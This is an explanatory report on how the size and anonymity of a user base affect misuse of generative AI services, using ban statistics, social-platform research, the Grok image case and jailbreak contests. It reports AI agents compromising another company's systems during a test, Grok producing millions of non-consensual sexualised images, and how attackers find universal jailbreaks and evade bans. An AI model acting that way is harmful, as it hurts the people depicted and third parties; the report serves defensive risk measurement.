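# How the size and anonymity of a user base change the misuse threat to generative models

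## Misuse, threat models and kinds of access

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, code or other material on request. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run these models on their own computers and let people use them over the internet. Most users want ordinary help, but a few want help that the company prohibits, such as help with fraud, hacking or weapons. How many people try to get such help and how often they succeed depend partly on who has access to the model. Some services are open to anyone with a browser, while others are open only to organisations that have proved their identity.

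### What counts as misuse

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, define misuse as the deliberate use of generative tools, by individuals or organisations, to assist or carry out actions that may cause harm. They include attacks on the systems themselves. Because the definition depends on intention, it excludes malfunctions, such as a chatbot giving a parent a made-up drug dose, even though these can cause harm.

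*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts severe risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user does. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, there is no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The paper adds a fourth category, structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or systems with no single one at fault. It acknowledges that real cases mix these categories.

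Misuse and misalignment need different remedies. Checking passports may keep out a malicious user, but it does nothing about a misaligned model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written shortly before the release of a model with strong hacking abilities, sets out plans for separate safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. It also describes an incident in which AI agents compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The incident was serious, but this report does not count it as misuse because no malicious user was behind it.

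Marchal and colleagues found political campaigning and self-promotion that blurred the line between authentic and fake without breaking any tool's terms of service. From here on, a *misuse attempt* means one request, or one connected series of requests, made to obtain *prohibited* help, so these borderline cases don't count. Any count of attempts therefore depends on the provider's rules, and two companies with different rules would report different numbers for identical conduct.

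### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, what skills and resources they would have, what they would be trying to achieve, and what kind of access they would use. Shah and colleagues frame the task as asking what the AI system can do, what an adversary would do with that ability, and what kinds of adversary might be involved. The aim is to identify a realistic way the model could lead to harm.

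In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes six attributes for describing an adversary: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers seldom specify that much. Zhang checked twelve developers' published safety policies, as they stood in April 2026, for descriptions of people who might misuse models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The coding company Magic gave the most concrete description, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Amazon referred to "a non-subject matter expert". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described nobody. Zhang objects, rightly it seems, that a phrase like "well-resourced" gives a tester nothing to calibrate against.

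A full profile of this kind describes only one adversary. Comparing a consumer service with an enterprise one also requires knowing how many such people have access and how they get it. A fraudster with no technical training, an afternoon to spare and a free account under a false name poses a different threat from an employee of a verified company who misuses the employer's access, though the two may be equally skilled.

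Most early misuse of generative models seems to have required little skill. Marchal and colleagues collected 191 cases, mostly from press reports between January 2023 and March 2024, and most needed minimal technical expertise. But the press tends to miss covert operations, and models then could do far less on a user's behalf than current ones can.

### Accounts, keys and safeguards

A provider records each user's activity under an account. The user can type into a chat window or create an *API key*, a secret string that lets software use the model, with the provider billing the account holder. With a key, a program can send thousands of requests without anyone typing them. The provider can see which account is paying but often can't see who is using the model.

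Safeguards work at three levels. The model may refuse requests that its developer trained it to decline. If it doesn't refuse, a separate program called a filter may block the request or the answer. The provider may also ban the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the company revokes the user's access for a serious violation. The company may then also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

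Published success rates often cover only the first level, the model itself. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) to seek hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is not the success rate of real attempts, because filters provide a further check and real users send a different mix of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, a safety report on another model, states that its own figures also describe the model without the other layers, and that the company expects lower rates of prohibited answers in actual use.

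A provider can refuse or filter a single request without knowing who sent it, but a ban works only to the extent that the provider can recognise the banned person when they return.

### The range of access

The most open kind of access requires no log-in. OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* explains that people in most supported countries can use ChatGPT without an account, but they can have only one conversation at a time and can return to it only during the same session in the same browser. According to OpenAI's *Start using ChatGPT instantly*, when the company introduced this option, it blocked a wider range of topics for these users, about whom it knew least, than for users with accounts.

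An email address costs almost nothing to replace, and a phone number costs more. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, the company requires every new Claude user to receive a text message, rejects internet-based numbers and allows at most three accounts per number. According to OpenAI's *Phone only signups*, the company generally frees a number for reuse 30 days after its owner deletes an account, unless it had disabled the account for a violation. A payment card is stronger evidence of identity because a bank has usually identified the holder, though the AI company sees only the card details.

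The next step is to check documents. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a check of a physical government ID, sometimes with a selfie, and lets each individual verify only one account or organisation. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* adds a legal name, an address and a registration number for businesses. The last step is vetting, in which the provider also asks what the organisation wants the model for. Very few users have this kind of access. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to roughly 50 partners in April 2026, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more that June.

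*Open consumer deployment* covers every level of access from no log-in to a payment card. Anyone can get access with little or no proof of identity. *Identity-verified enterprise deployment* covers organisations that have proved their identity and signed a contract. A private customer who has shown a passport falls between the two. Models with downloadable weights fall outside this scale because, as Zhang notes, their developers can neither monitor use nor withdraw access. They still matter because misusers can switch to them when a provider restricts access to its own model.

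One underlying model is currently offered at both ends of the range of access, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is publicly available and has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 goes only to vetted organisations. The pair makes a poor natural experiment on the effect of access, because the company changed the safeguards as well. If misuse differed between the two, the totals would not show which change was responsible.

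### Three questions inside anonymity

Calling users "anonymous" conflates three questions: whether the provider knows who a user is, whether it can tell that separate sessions or accounts belong to the same person or group (*linkability*), and whether a banned user can come back.

Computer security has long distinguished between knowing who a user is and being able to hold them accountable. *Privacy and Anonymity* (2014) quotes the Common Criteria, a standard under which a pseudonymous user hides their identity but can still be accountable for what they do.

 
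*Privacy and Anonymity* defines unlinkability separately, as a lack of the information needed to tell whether two activities are related.

A provider may be able to tell users apart without knowing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a digital credential that an issuer gives to each person only once. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and the service learns only that a real person holds a valid credential and, if the person agrees, that they have not used it there before. A provider could then limit each person to one account per issuer without learning anyone's name. Conversely, a provider may know a business customer's name but be unable to tell apart the thousands of users that the business serves through one API key.

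| What the user shows | Does the provider know who it is? | Can it link sessions? | What does a return after a ban take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Barely, beyond one browser session | Almost nothing |
| Email address | No | Within the account | A new address |
| Phone number | Indirectly, through the phone company | Across accounts on that number | A new number |
| Payment card | Indirectly, through the bank | Across accounts on that card | Another card |
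| Identity document | Yes | Across everything under that document | Another person's identity |
| Vetting as an organisation | The organisation, not always the individual | Within the customer's account | Another organisation that passes |

These are tendencies. Providers also have technical traces to go on, and people can borrow or buy accounts at every level.

### A formula for expected successes

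Four numbers give a first estimate of how much misuse gets through:

**expected successes = N × m × a × s**

N is the number of users in some period, and m is the *misuser share*, the fraction of them who try to misuse the model. The average number of attempts per misuser is a, and s is the fraction of all attempts that end in *successful evasion*, meaning that the person gets the prohibited help despite the safeguards.

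As an illustration with round numbers, if a service has 100 million users and 1 in 10,000 tries to misuse it, there are 10,000 misusers. If each makes 20 attempts, and 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the expected number of successes is 200 out of 200,000 attempts. The safeguards still look strong to any one misuser, whose 20 attempts give only about a 2% chance of success. With the same rates and 10,000 users, the expected number of successes is 0.02.

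Averages can hide large differences between misusers. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 misusers are skilled, make 200 attempts each and succeed once in 200 attempts, for a total of 100 successes. The other 9,900 could make about 18 attempts each, succeed once in 1,800, and produce another 100. The totals are unchanged, but 1% of the misusers obtain half of the prohibited help, and a safeguard that stops only beginners would not prevent any of that half.

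The formula also doesn't measure harm. It counts a phishing email and a working cyberattack tool as one success each, so it makes sense to apply it to one kind of prohibited help at a time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, another safety report, argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps with barriers along the way. If the steps were independent, a project that needed three pieces of help, each with a 1 in 10 chance of getting through, would succeed 1 time in 1,000. The real chance is probably higher, because someone who has found a way past one barrier is more likely to get past the next.

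A larger user base directly increases N. It may also change the other terms if wider access attracts different kinds of people or if users share what they discover, but this needs to be tested. Anonymity mainly affects m, a and s. People may never attempt misuse if the provider could identify them to the police, which lowers m. Linking sessions can lower s because OpenAI's automated systems look for unsafe patterns that only appear across conversations, and this requires knowing which conversations belong to the same user.

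Anonymity affects *a*, the number of attempts per misuser, by making bans easier to evade. Suppose the provider in the example bans each misuser after 5 attempts. If the bans hold, *a* falls from 20 to 5 and expected successes fall from 200 to 50. If every banned user returns three times on a disposable account, *a* goes back to 20 and expected successes to 200, while the 10,000 misusers appear as 40,000 in the provider's statistics.

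Identity checks also reduce the number of users, N, because some honest users will not bother with them. So if total misuse falls after a new check, that is weak evidence of deterrence unless misuse per user also falls.

### Why social platforms are useful evidence

User-content platforms, such as social networks, forums and wikis, have dealt with misuse for about two decades, and a profession called trust and safety grew up around the problem. Like consumer AI services today, these platforms have had enormous numbers of users, accounts that are easy to create, automated detection and banned users who come back. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, held workshops with 43 trust and safety experts on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism, all of which also matter for generative models. The platforms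 have a longer record than AI providers on questions such as whether real names deter misuse and whether bans last.

Experience with abuse on online forums applies only partly to generative models, because a private chat has no audience. Other people can see a forum post and report it, and Kelley and colleagues describe a field that historically worked by reacting to such reports. The only witness to a chat with a model is usually the person who made the request, so the provider's own systems have to detect misuse. The lack of an audience also changes motives. Someone who insults strangers to get a reaction gets little from a chatbot, so harassment rates on forums are a doubtful guide to m. Fraud rates may be a better guide, since fraudsters want money rather than attention.

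The harm also usually happens outside the service. Potapov's article *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, written for the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation, describes someone who uses a text generator to write blackmail messages and then sends them elsewhere. The messages may not be explicit enough to trigger a filter. A social network can count how many people saw a harmful post before it was removed, but an AI provider has the request and the answer and seldom learns what the user did next.

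## How abuse attempts grow with the number of users

If the share of users who attempt misuse and the number of attempts each makes stay fixed, doubling the number of users doubles the number of attempts. More generally, attempts may grow in proportion to N^β, where N is the number of users and β is 1 in the fixed case. If β is 1.2, ten times the users make about 16 times the attempts. If β is 0.8, they make only about six times as many.

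β could exceed 1 if users share what they discover or if publicity attracts more misusers. It could fall below 1 if determined misusers arrive early. Suppose 5,000 professional fraudsters want to use a chatbot and all sign up in its first year. If 100 million schoolchildren and office workers join later, few of them will be fraudsters, so m falls as N rises.

Estimating β requires counts of attempts and users on the same basis, over time or across services of different sizes. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for a generative model. The only available data are proxies for attempts, such as account removals, complaints and bans, and most have serious flaws.

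### Fake accounts on Facebook

Meta publishes the number of fake Facebook accounts it acts against each quarter. Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that it acted against about 1.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and that its systems found 99.9% of them before any user complained. The total had fallen from 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025, then risen by 60% over the next six months. User numbers change far more slowly. Meta (2026) told investors that 3.6 billion people a day used its apps in June 2026, 3% more than a year before.

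The number of fake accounts removed each year also varies widely. It fell from 6.5 billion in 2021 to 2.6 billion in 2023, then rose to 4.3 billion in 2024. These figures come from Meta data compiled by VAB, a video advertising trade body whose members compete with Meta for advertisers, and reproduced by PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. In 2019, Facebook removed 2.7 fake accounts for every monthly user.

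Facebook's removals of fake accounts nearly doubled in one quarter in early 2019, from 1.2 billion to 2.2 billion (Segarra, 2019, *Facebook Removed 2.2 Billion Fake Accounts This Year*). The company's explanation, in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* (Schultz, 2019), was that crude attacks dominate the count. If one spammer creates a million accounts from a single internet address and Facebook deletes them within minutes, before anyone has seen them, the total still rises by a million. The total excludes sign-ups that Facebook blocks outright, and because it blocks whole ranges of addresses, it can't know how many attempts it has turned away. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still leaves out blocked attempts and still includes harmless profiles that people create for a business or a pet.

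A better sign-up filter would lower the number of removals even if attackers tried just as hard, so removals are nearly useless for estimating β.

### Prevalence

Schultz recommended *prevalence* instead, which for fake accounts means the share of active accounts that are fake. In a report under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fakes made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Removals rose by 59% between those quarters. The share of fakes seems to have risen by much less, but the exact increase is uncertain because the figures are rounded to whole percentages.

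For posts, prevalence means the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) described how it samples the content people see and labels how much of it breaks the rules. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20% to 0.21%. Prevalence stayed about the same in most other categories.

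This method removes the distortion from crude mass attacks, but it doesn't count attempts either. It measures the abuse that got past the safeguards, weighted by views. A post that Facebook deletes before anyone sees it has no views, so it can't enter the sample.

The estimates also depend on the people doing the labelling. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to changes in reviewer training and workflows. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) also reports that a faulty query slightly inflated the fake-account estimate for one quarter.

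If β were 1, we would expect prevalence to stay roughly steady as a service grew, provided that enforcement stayed equally good. Outsiders can't easily check whether enforcement did.

An AI provider couldn't copy the method exactly, because a private chat usually has only one viewer. It could instead label a random sample of conversations and record how many different users made prohibited requests. That would come much closer to measuring m and a than counting bans would.

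### A few people do most of it

Abuse can be even more concentrated than in the earlier example, where 1% of misusers obtained half of the prohibited help. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) found an extreme case in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*. They matched US voter records to Twitter accounts to build a panel of 16,442 accounts belonging to real voters. They then searched the panel's tweets from August to early December 2016 for links to 300 websites that they had classed as sources of fake news.

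About 16 people, 0.1% of the panel, made 79.8% of the shares. The median member of this group tweeted 71 times a day, compared with 0.1 times for the median panel member. The researchers thought many of these accounts were probably partly automated.

Sixteen people are too few to generalise from, but a much larger study of the 2020 election found nearly the same pattern. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) followed 664,391 registered voters and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the fake news. The researchers saw little sign of automation this time, and the heaviest sharers seem to have retweeted persistently by hand. Sharing a false story doesn't necessarily break a platform's rules, so both studies are only indirect evidence about misuse.

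Hostility between groups is similarly lopsided. Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, analysed 40 months of data from Reddit, a site made up of separate communities called subreddits. They looked for posts in one subreddit that linked to a discussion in another, and checked whether the first subreddit's members then commented there more than comparison threads would predict. A text classifier judged whether the linking post was hostile.

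Of 137,113 links between 36,000 communities, 1,809 set off a hostile influx. Fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of these conflicts, and fewer than 0.1% started 38%. Very active members wrote the posts that set off the conflicts, while much less active members wrote most of the comments. The classifier that identified the conflicts was right only about 80% of the time in tests, so some of the 1,809 are probably wrong. But random errors would tend to spread the conflicts across more communities, so they are unlikely to explain the concentration.

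The number of users may partly explain the number of abuse attempts. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) reports that larger subreddits tend to get into more conflicts because they have more users, though most are minor.

Abuse attempts can grow in proportion to the number of users even if a few heavy abusers make most of them. If one user in 1,000 is a heavy abuser regardless of the size of the service, twice as many users will bring twice as many heavy abusers on average. Chance matters more on a small service. A service with 100 users has about a 90% chance of having no heavy abusers, while a service with 10,000 can expect about ten. A small business service's clean record may therefore be due to good safeguards or just to its size. On a large service, total attempts can rise or fall sharply because a few dozen people change their habits, even if the number of users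 stays the same.

### Sudden growth on Reddit

Members of online forums often complain that growth ruins their forums. The standard example is Usenet, an early discussion network where new university students arrived every September and annoyed the regulars until they learned the customs. In September 1993, America Online gave all its members access, and from then on newcomers arrived all year round.

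In *Better When It Was Smaller?*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) tested this complaint on ten subreddits that Reddit's administrators had added to the default set for new users in 2013 and 2014. Because the choice came from outside the communities, the effects of growth are easier to separate from its causes. One of the subreddits, NotTheOnion, went from 239,805 subscribers to more than 3 million in a year. The researchers collected 45.7 million comments and compared the 12 months before the change with the first 6 months of growth and the 12 months after that.

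The average score of a comment (upvotes minus downvotes) dropped by about a third of a point during the first six months and then rose to about a third of a point above its old level. The share of comments containing phrases such as "shitpost" or "troll post" fell by about 0.1 percentage points from a base of around 1%.

This is evidence that growth in itself doesn't make behaviour worse. But if the rate of bad comments stays flat, their number still grows in proportion to the total. If 1% of comments draw complaints and the number of comments triples, complaints triple too. The results therefore fit a β of about 1.

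Scores and complaints measure how people received the content, not how many tried to abuse the forum, so they don't establish whether abuse attempts grew with the number of users. Newcomers may have outvoted unhappy regulars. Scores were also about 0.6 points higher in months when moderators deleted more than roughly a tenth of comments, so the deletions may have masked a rise in bad behaviour. Reddit's administrators chose which communities to promote, so troubled ones may never have had the chance to grow this way.

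There is also some evidence that people become more active in larger groups. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) finds that larger subreddits have a wider spread of comments per user, with relatively fewer people who comment only once or twice. The study randomly reassigned users to subreddits, keeping each person's number of comments the same, and found that the pattern couldn't be explained by larger groups being more likely to include a rare enthusiast by chance. If misusers behave like other users, a would rise with N and β would be somewhat above 1, but that is a guess, since the study covers comments of all kinds.

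### Anthropic's ban counts

For AI services, the most regularly published figure is Anthropic's count of banned accounts. The series begins in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and continues in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), a web page that the company updates every six months. The two most recent counts come from the January and July editions of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Compared with previous half-year | Child-safety figure | Unit of the child-safety figure |
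|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | – | 421 | Pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 0.6 times | 613 | Pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 2.1 times | 5,005 | Pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 7.9 times | 15,079 | Reports |

Anthropic doesn't publish the number of users alongside these figures. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) describes the best available guide to recent growth, an analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers up to early March. Claude's paid subscribers had more than doubled in 2026. If the whole user base also doubled in the first half of the year, bans per user roughly quadrupled. However, card data don't cover free accounts, which are easier to open and may well account for most of the bans.

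Taken literally, an eightfold rise in bans while users doubled would put β at about 3. But bans fell by 37% in the first half of 2025, apparently while use of Claude was growing, which would make β negative. No stable relationship between users and attempts could produce both results, so something else must be driving the number of bans.

One possible explanation for the rise in bans is a broader definition of a ban. The two 2025 publications mention only violations of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. Both 2026 publications add breaches of the company's terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which restricts where people may use Claude. A student in an unsupported country could therefore lose an account even if they only asked for help with an essay. Anthropic doesn't say how many bans fall under each policy. The broader definition can't explain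 the latest jump on its own, because it was already in place when the count was 1.45 million.

The number of bans also depends on detection. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company runs several classifiers at once, each a Claude model set up to spot a particular kind of violation. A new or more sensitive classifier can raise the number of bans overnight even if users behave as before.

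Replacement accounts also inflate the count of banned accounts, since Anthropic may ban the same person or group many times. Some banned users did nothing wrong and get their accounts back on appeal. The count leaves out people whose misuse the classifiers miss. So the number of people who misused Claude in those six months could be higher or lower than 11.4 million.

### Child-safety reports

Anthropic's reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children cover a narrow category, which seems to make them a firmer measure, but the unit changed. The first three figures in the table count pieces of content, while the latest counts reports, and one report can cover several pieces. The apparent tripling between late 2025 and early 2026 may therefore understate the rise.

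The detection methods also changed. Up to mid-2025, Anthropic described only hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with a database of known abuse images. It then added classifiers that can recognise new material. Because the methods changed, we can infer little about users from the increase from 613 to 5,005.

The July 2026 edition allows a slightly better comparison because it separates the methods. Hash matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports, classifiers for new material 2,018, and other concerns such as grooming 193. (The company doesn't explain the other 254.) If each hash-matching report covered at least one separate image, there were at least 2.5 times as many matches with known images as in the previous half-year, when all methods together found 5,005 pieces of content. That minimum is much less than the eightfold rise in bans.

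Most of these reports also record uploads of existing illegal images, not the misuse attempts in the formula. The hash match that identifies such an image doesn't show what, if anything, the uploader asked the model to do with it. Social networks, where people send images to one another, report far more. Meta sent over 2.6 million reports from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the last quarter of 2025.

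### The Grok case

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to create or alter images. xAI added image editing in December 2025. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini, and users began asking for similar pictures of other people, mostly women, without their consent.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. X's head of product reported record engagement at the time, but the number of people on X can't have grown nearly that much. Either far more of the existing users made requests, or they made more requests each, because a new feature had suddenly become famous.

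Conger and colleagues made one of the two estimates of how many of the images were sexualised. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or at least 1.8 million, were sexualised.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days of output, which The Independent puts at 4.6 million images. It classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million in all. The group's figure is higher partly because it included men and children and covered two more days. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, and the group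 estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither estimate is a count of abusive requests. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the campaign group didn't look at the prompts or the original photographs, or determine whether the people shown had consented. Some of the requests also may not have broken X's rules at the time, because X didn't announce a block on putting real people into bikinis and similar clothing until mid-January.

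X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January (some reports say 9 January), and the number of images fell sharply. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found a share of 53% in about 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported a share below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

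If the payment limit had simply removed users at random, the number of images would have fallen, but the share showing people in minimal attire would have stayed the same. That share fell, so something else changed too. Paying users may have been less interested in such images, or less willing to request them from an account linked to a payment card. Interest in the trend may have been fading. X may also have tightened its filters before announcing the wider block on 14 January, and AI Forensics thinks the drop suggests new safeguards. Because all this happened within a week, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the payment limit. Some users may also have moved to Grok's own app and website, which could still produce much more explicit images.

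The abuse continued at a lower level. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March by loading its latest replies at random times of day. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as explicit requests for intimate images of a real person that Grok had fulfilled. A human reviewer then confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the conversations with available images. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Even if every conversation with a missing image had been abusive, the share would have been below 6%.

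The campaign group counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, whatever the user had asked for, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person. Because the definitions differ, the figures of 65% and 3% of images do not show that abuse fell.

Their study is more useful for counting misusers as well as misuse, which few studies do. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of the people in the sample who had asked for an image. The share who *tried* was probably higher, because the researchers counted only requests that Grok fulfilled. As a value for m, 4.2% is hundreds of times the 1 in 10,000 in the earlier illustration. But it would be a poor guess for the users of a general-purpose chatbot, because it applies to one kind of request, on a service with unusually weak safeguards, among people who were already generating images.

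Here too, a few people were responsible for much of the abuse. Of the 839 users, 170 appeared more than once and accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active accounted for 20%, or about 34 cases each. Permanently stopping those nine people would have prevented a fifth of the confirmed abuse and left X's user base almost the same size.

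## How many attempts succeed, and how many are caught

A safeguard that stops almost every attempt can still fail regularly on a large service, simply because there are so many attempts. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance p of success and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

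**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1% for 1,000 attempts, 63% for a million and 99.995% for ten million. A million attempts produce one success on average, but some batches of a million will have none and others will have two or three.

In the earlier example, a service with 100 million users received 200,000 attempts and a service with 10,000 users received 20. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a million, the larger service has an 18% chance of at least one success and the smaller has a 0.002% chance, even with identical safeguards.

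The formula also limits what a company can learn from a test. If testers make n attempts and all of them fail, p could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no successes. So even if all 1,000 attempts in a test fail, the success rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which would mean 600 successes on the larger service.

### Copying and learning

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because people copy each other. Suppose a million attempts consist of 1,000 different prompts, each sent 1,000 times, and a given prompt either always works or never does. If each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of being one that works, the chance of any success is 0.1%, rather than the 63% the formula gives for independent attempts. The average number of successes is still one, because a prompt that works succeeds all 1,000 times. In this case the formula overstates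 the chance of any success and understates how many successes there would be if one occurred.

Learning has the opposite effect. Someone whose attempt fails can change the next one, so p rises with repeated attempts. If p starts at one in a million and doubles after every 100 attempts, a person who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of success, compared with 0.1% if p stays the same. A ban interrupts this process, but the person keeps what they have learned.

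### Forecasting from small tests

No company can test a model on a billion prompts before releasing it, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to predict rare failures from a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. A model's answers vary at random, so a prompt that it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. The chance of this is the prompt's *elicitation probability*. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

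A few prompts may account for most of that chance. Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 10% and the rest have zero. The average is one in a million, but a test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including a dangerous one. The other 99% of the time, the measured risk would be zero.

Jones and colleagues therefore measure how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima such as floods, suggests that the score of the top 1-in-n prompt should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts they expect in real use.

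To test this method on misuse, the researchers had a Claude model write prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 test prompts, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

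A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most predictions were much closer than that, some of the others must have missed by a factor of 1,000 or more. Predictions of the chance of at least one harmful answer were somewhat more accurate, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20, when based on 1,000 test prompts. That chance could be high even when no single prompt was especially dangerous, because many tiny probabilities added up.

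In most of these experiments, the researchers counted only one specific sentence as a harmful answer, because calculating its probability takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

The method has two serious limits for estimating misuse. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones requires six. The test prompts and the "real" prompts also came from the same source, so the experiments did not include attackers who improved their prompts after a refusal. The forecasts may be a reasonable guide to casual attempts, but they probably understate the risk from people who keep trying.

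### Invited and open tests

Human testers learn from refusals. Anthropic has run an invited test and an open test of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological and other weapons. In both tests, participants mainly tried to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the prohibited questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invited test, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers both.

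| | Invited test | Open test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Prohibited questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants who got answers to all of them | None | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1 |

The figure of 339 may be too low. Anthropic's chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so anyone who failed it seems to be missing from the count.

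Luck could easily explain why the public test produced one universal jailbreak and the invited testers found none. If people find a universal jailbreak once in every 3,700 hours on average, there is a 28% chance that 4,720 hours will produce none. The difference is therefore weak evidence that opening the test to the public exposed a weakness that invited testers had missed.

The gap between four full sets of answers and none is harder to attribute to luck, but the tests differed in other ways. The invited testers faced two more questions and a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The open test apparently used a later version. It also had an automatic grader that told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, although in real use it could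 have investigated repeat offenders and fixed weaknesses.

The timing in the open test suggests that people were learning. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, and then four participants did on the sixth and seventh. If the chance of passing had been the same every day, all four passes would have fallen in the last two days less than 1% of the time. But some of the delay may be the time it takes to work through eight questions, and Anthropic only announced cash prizes on the third day.

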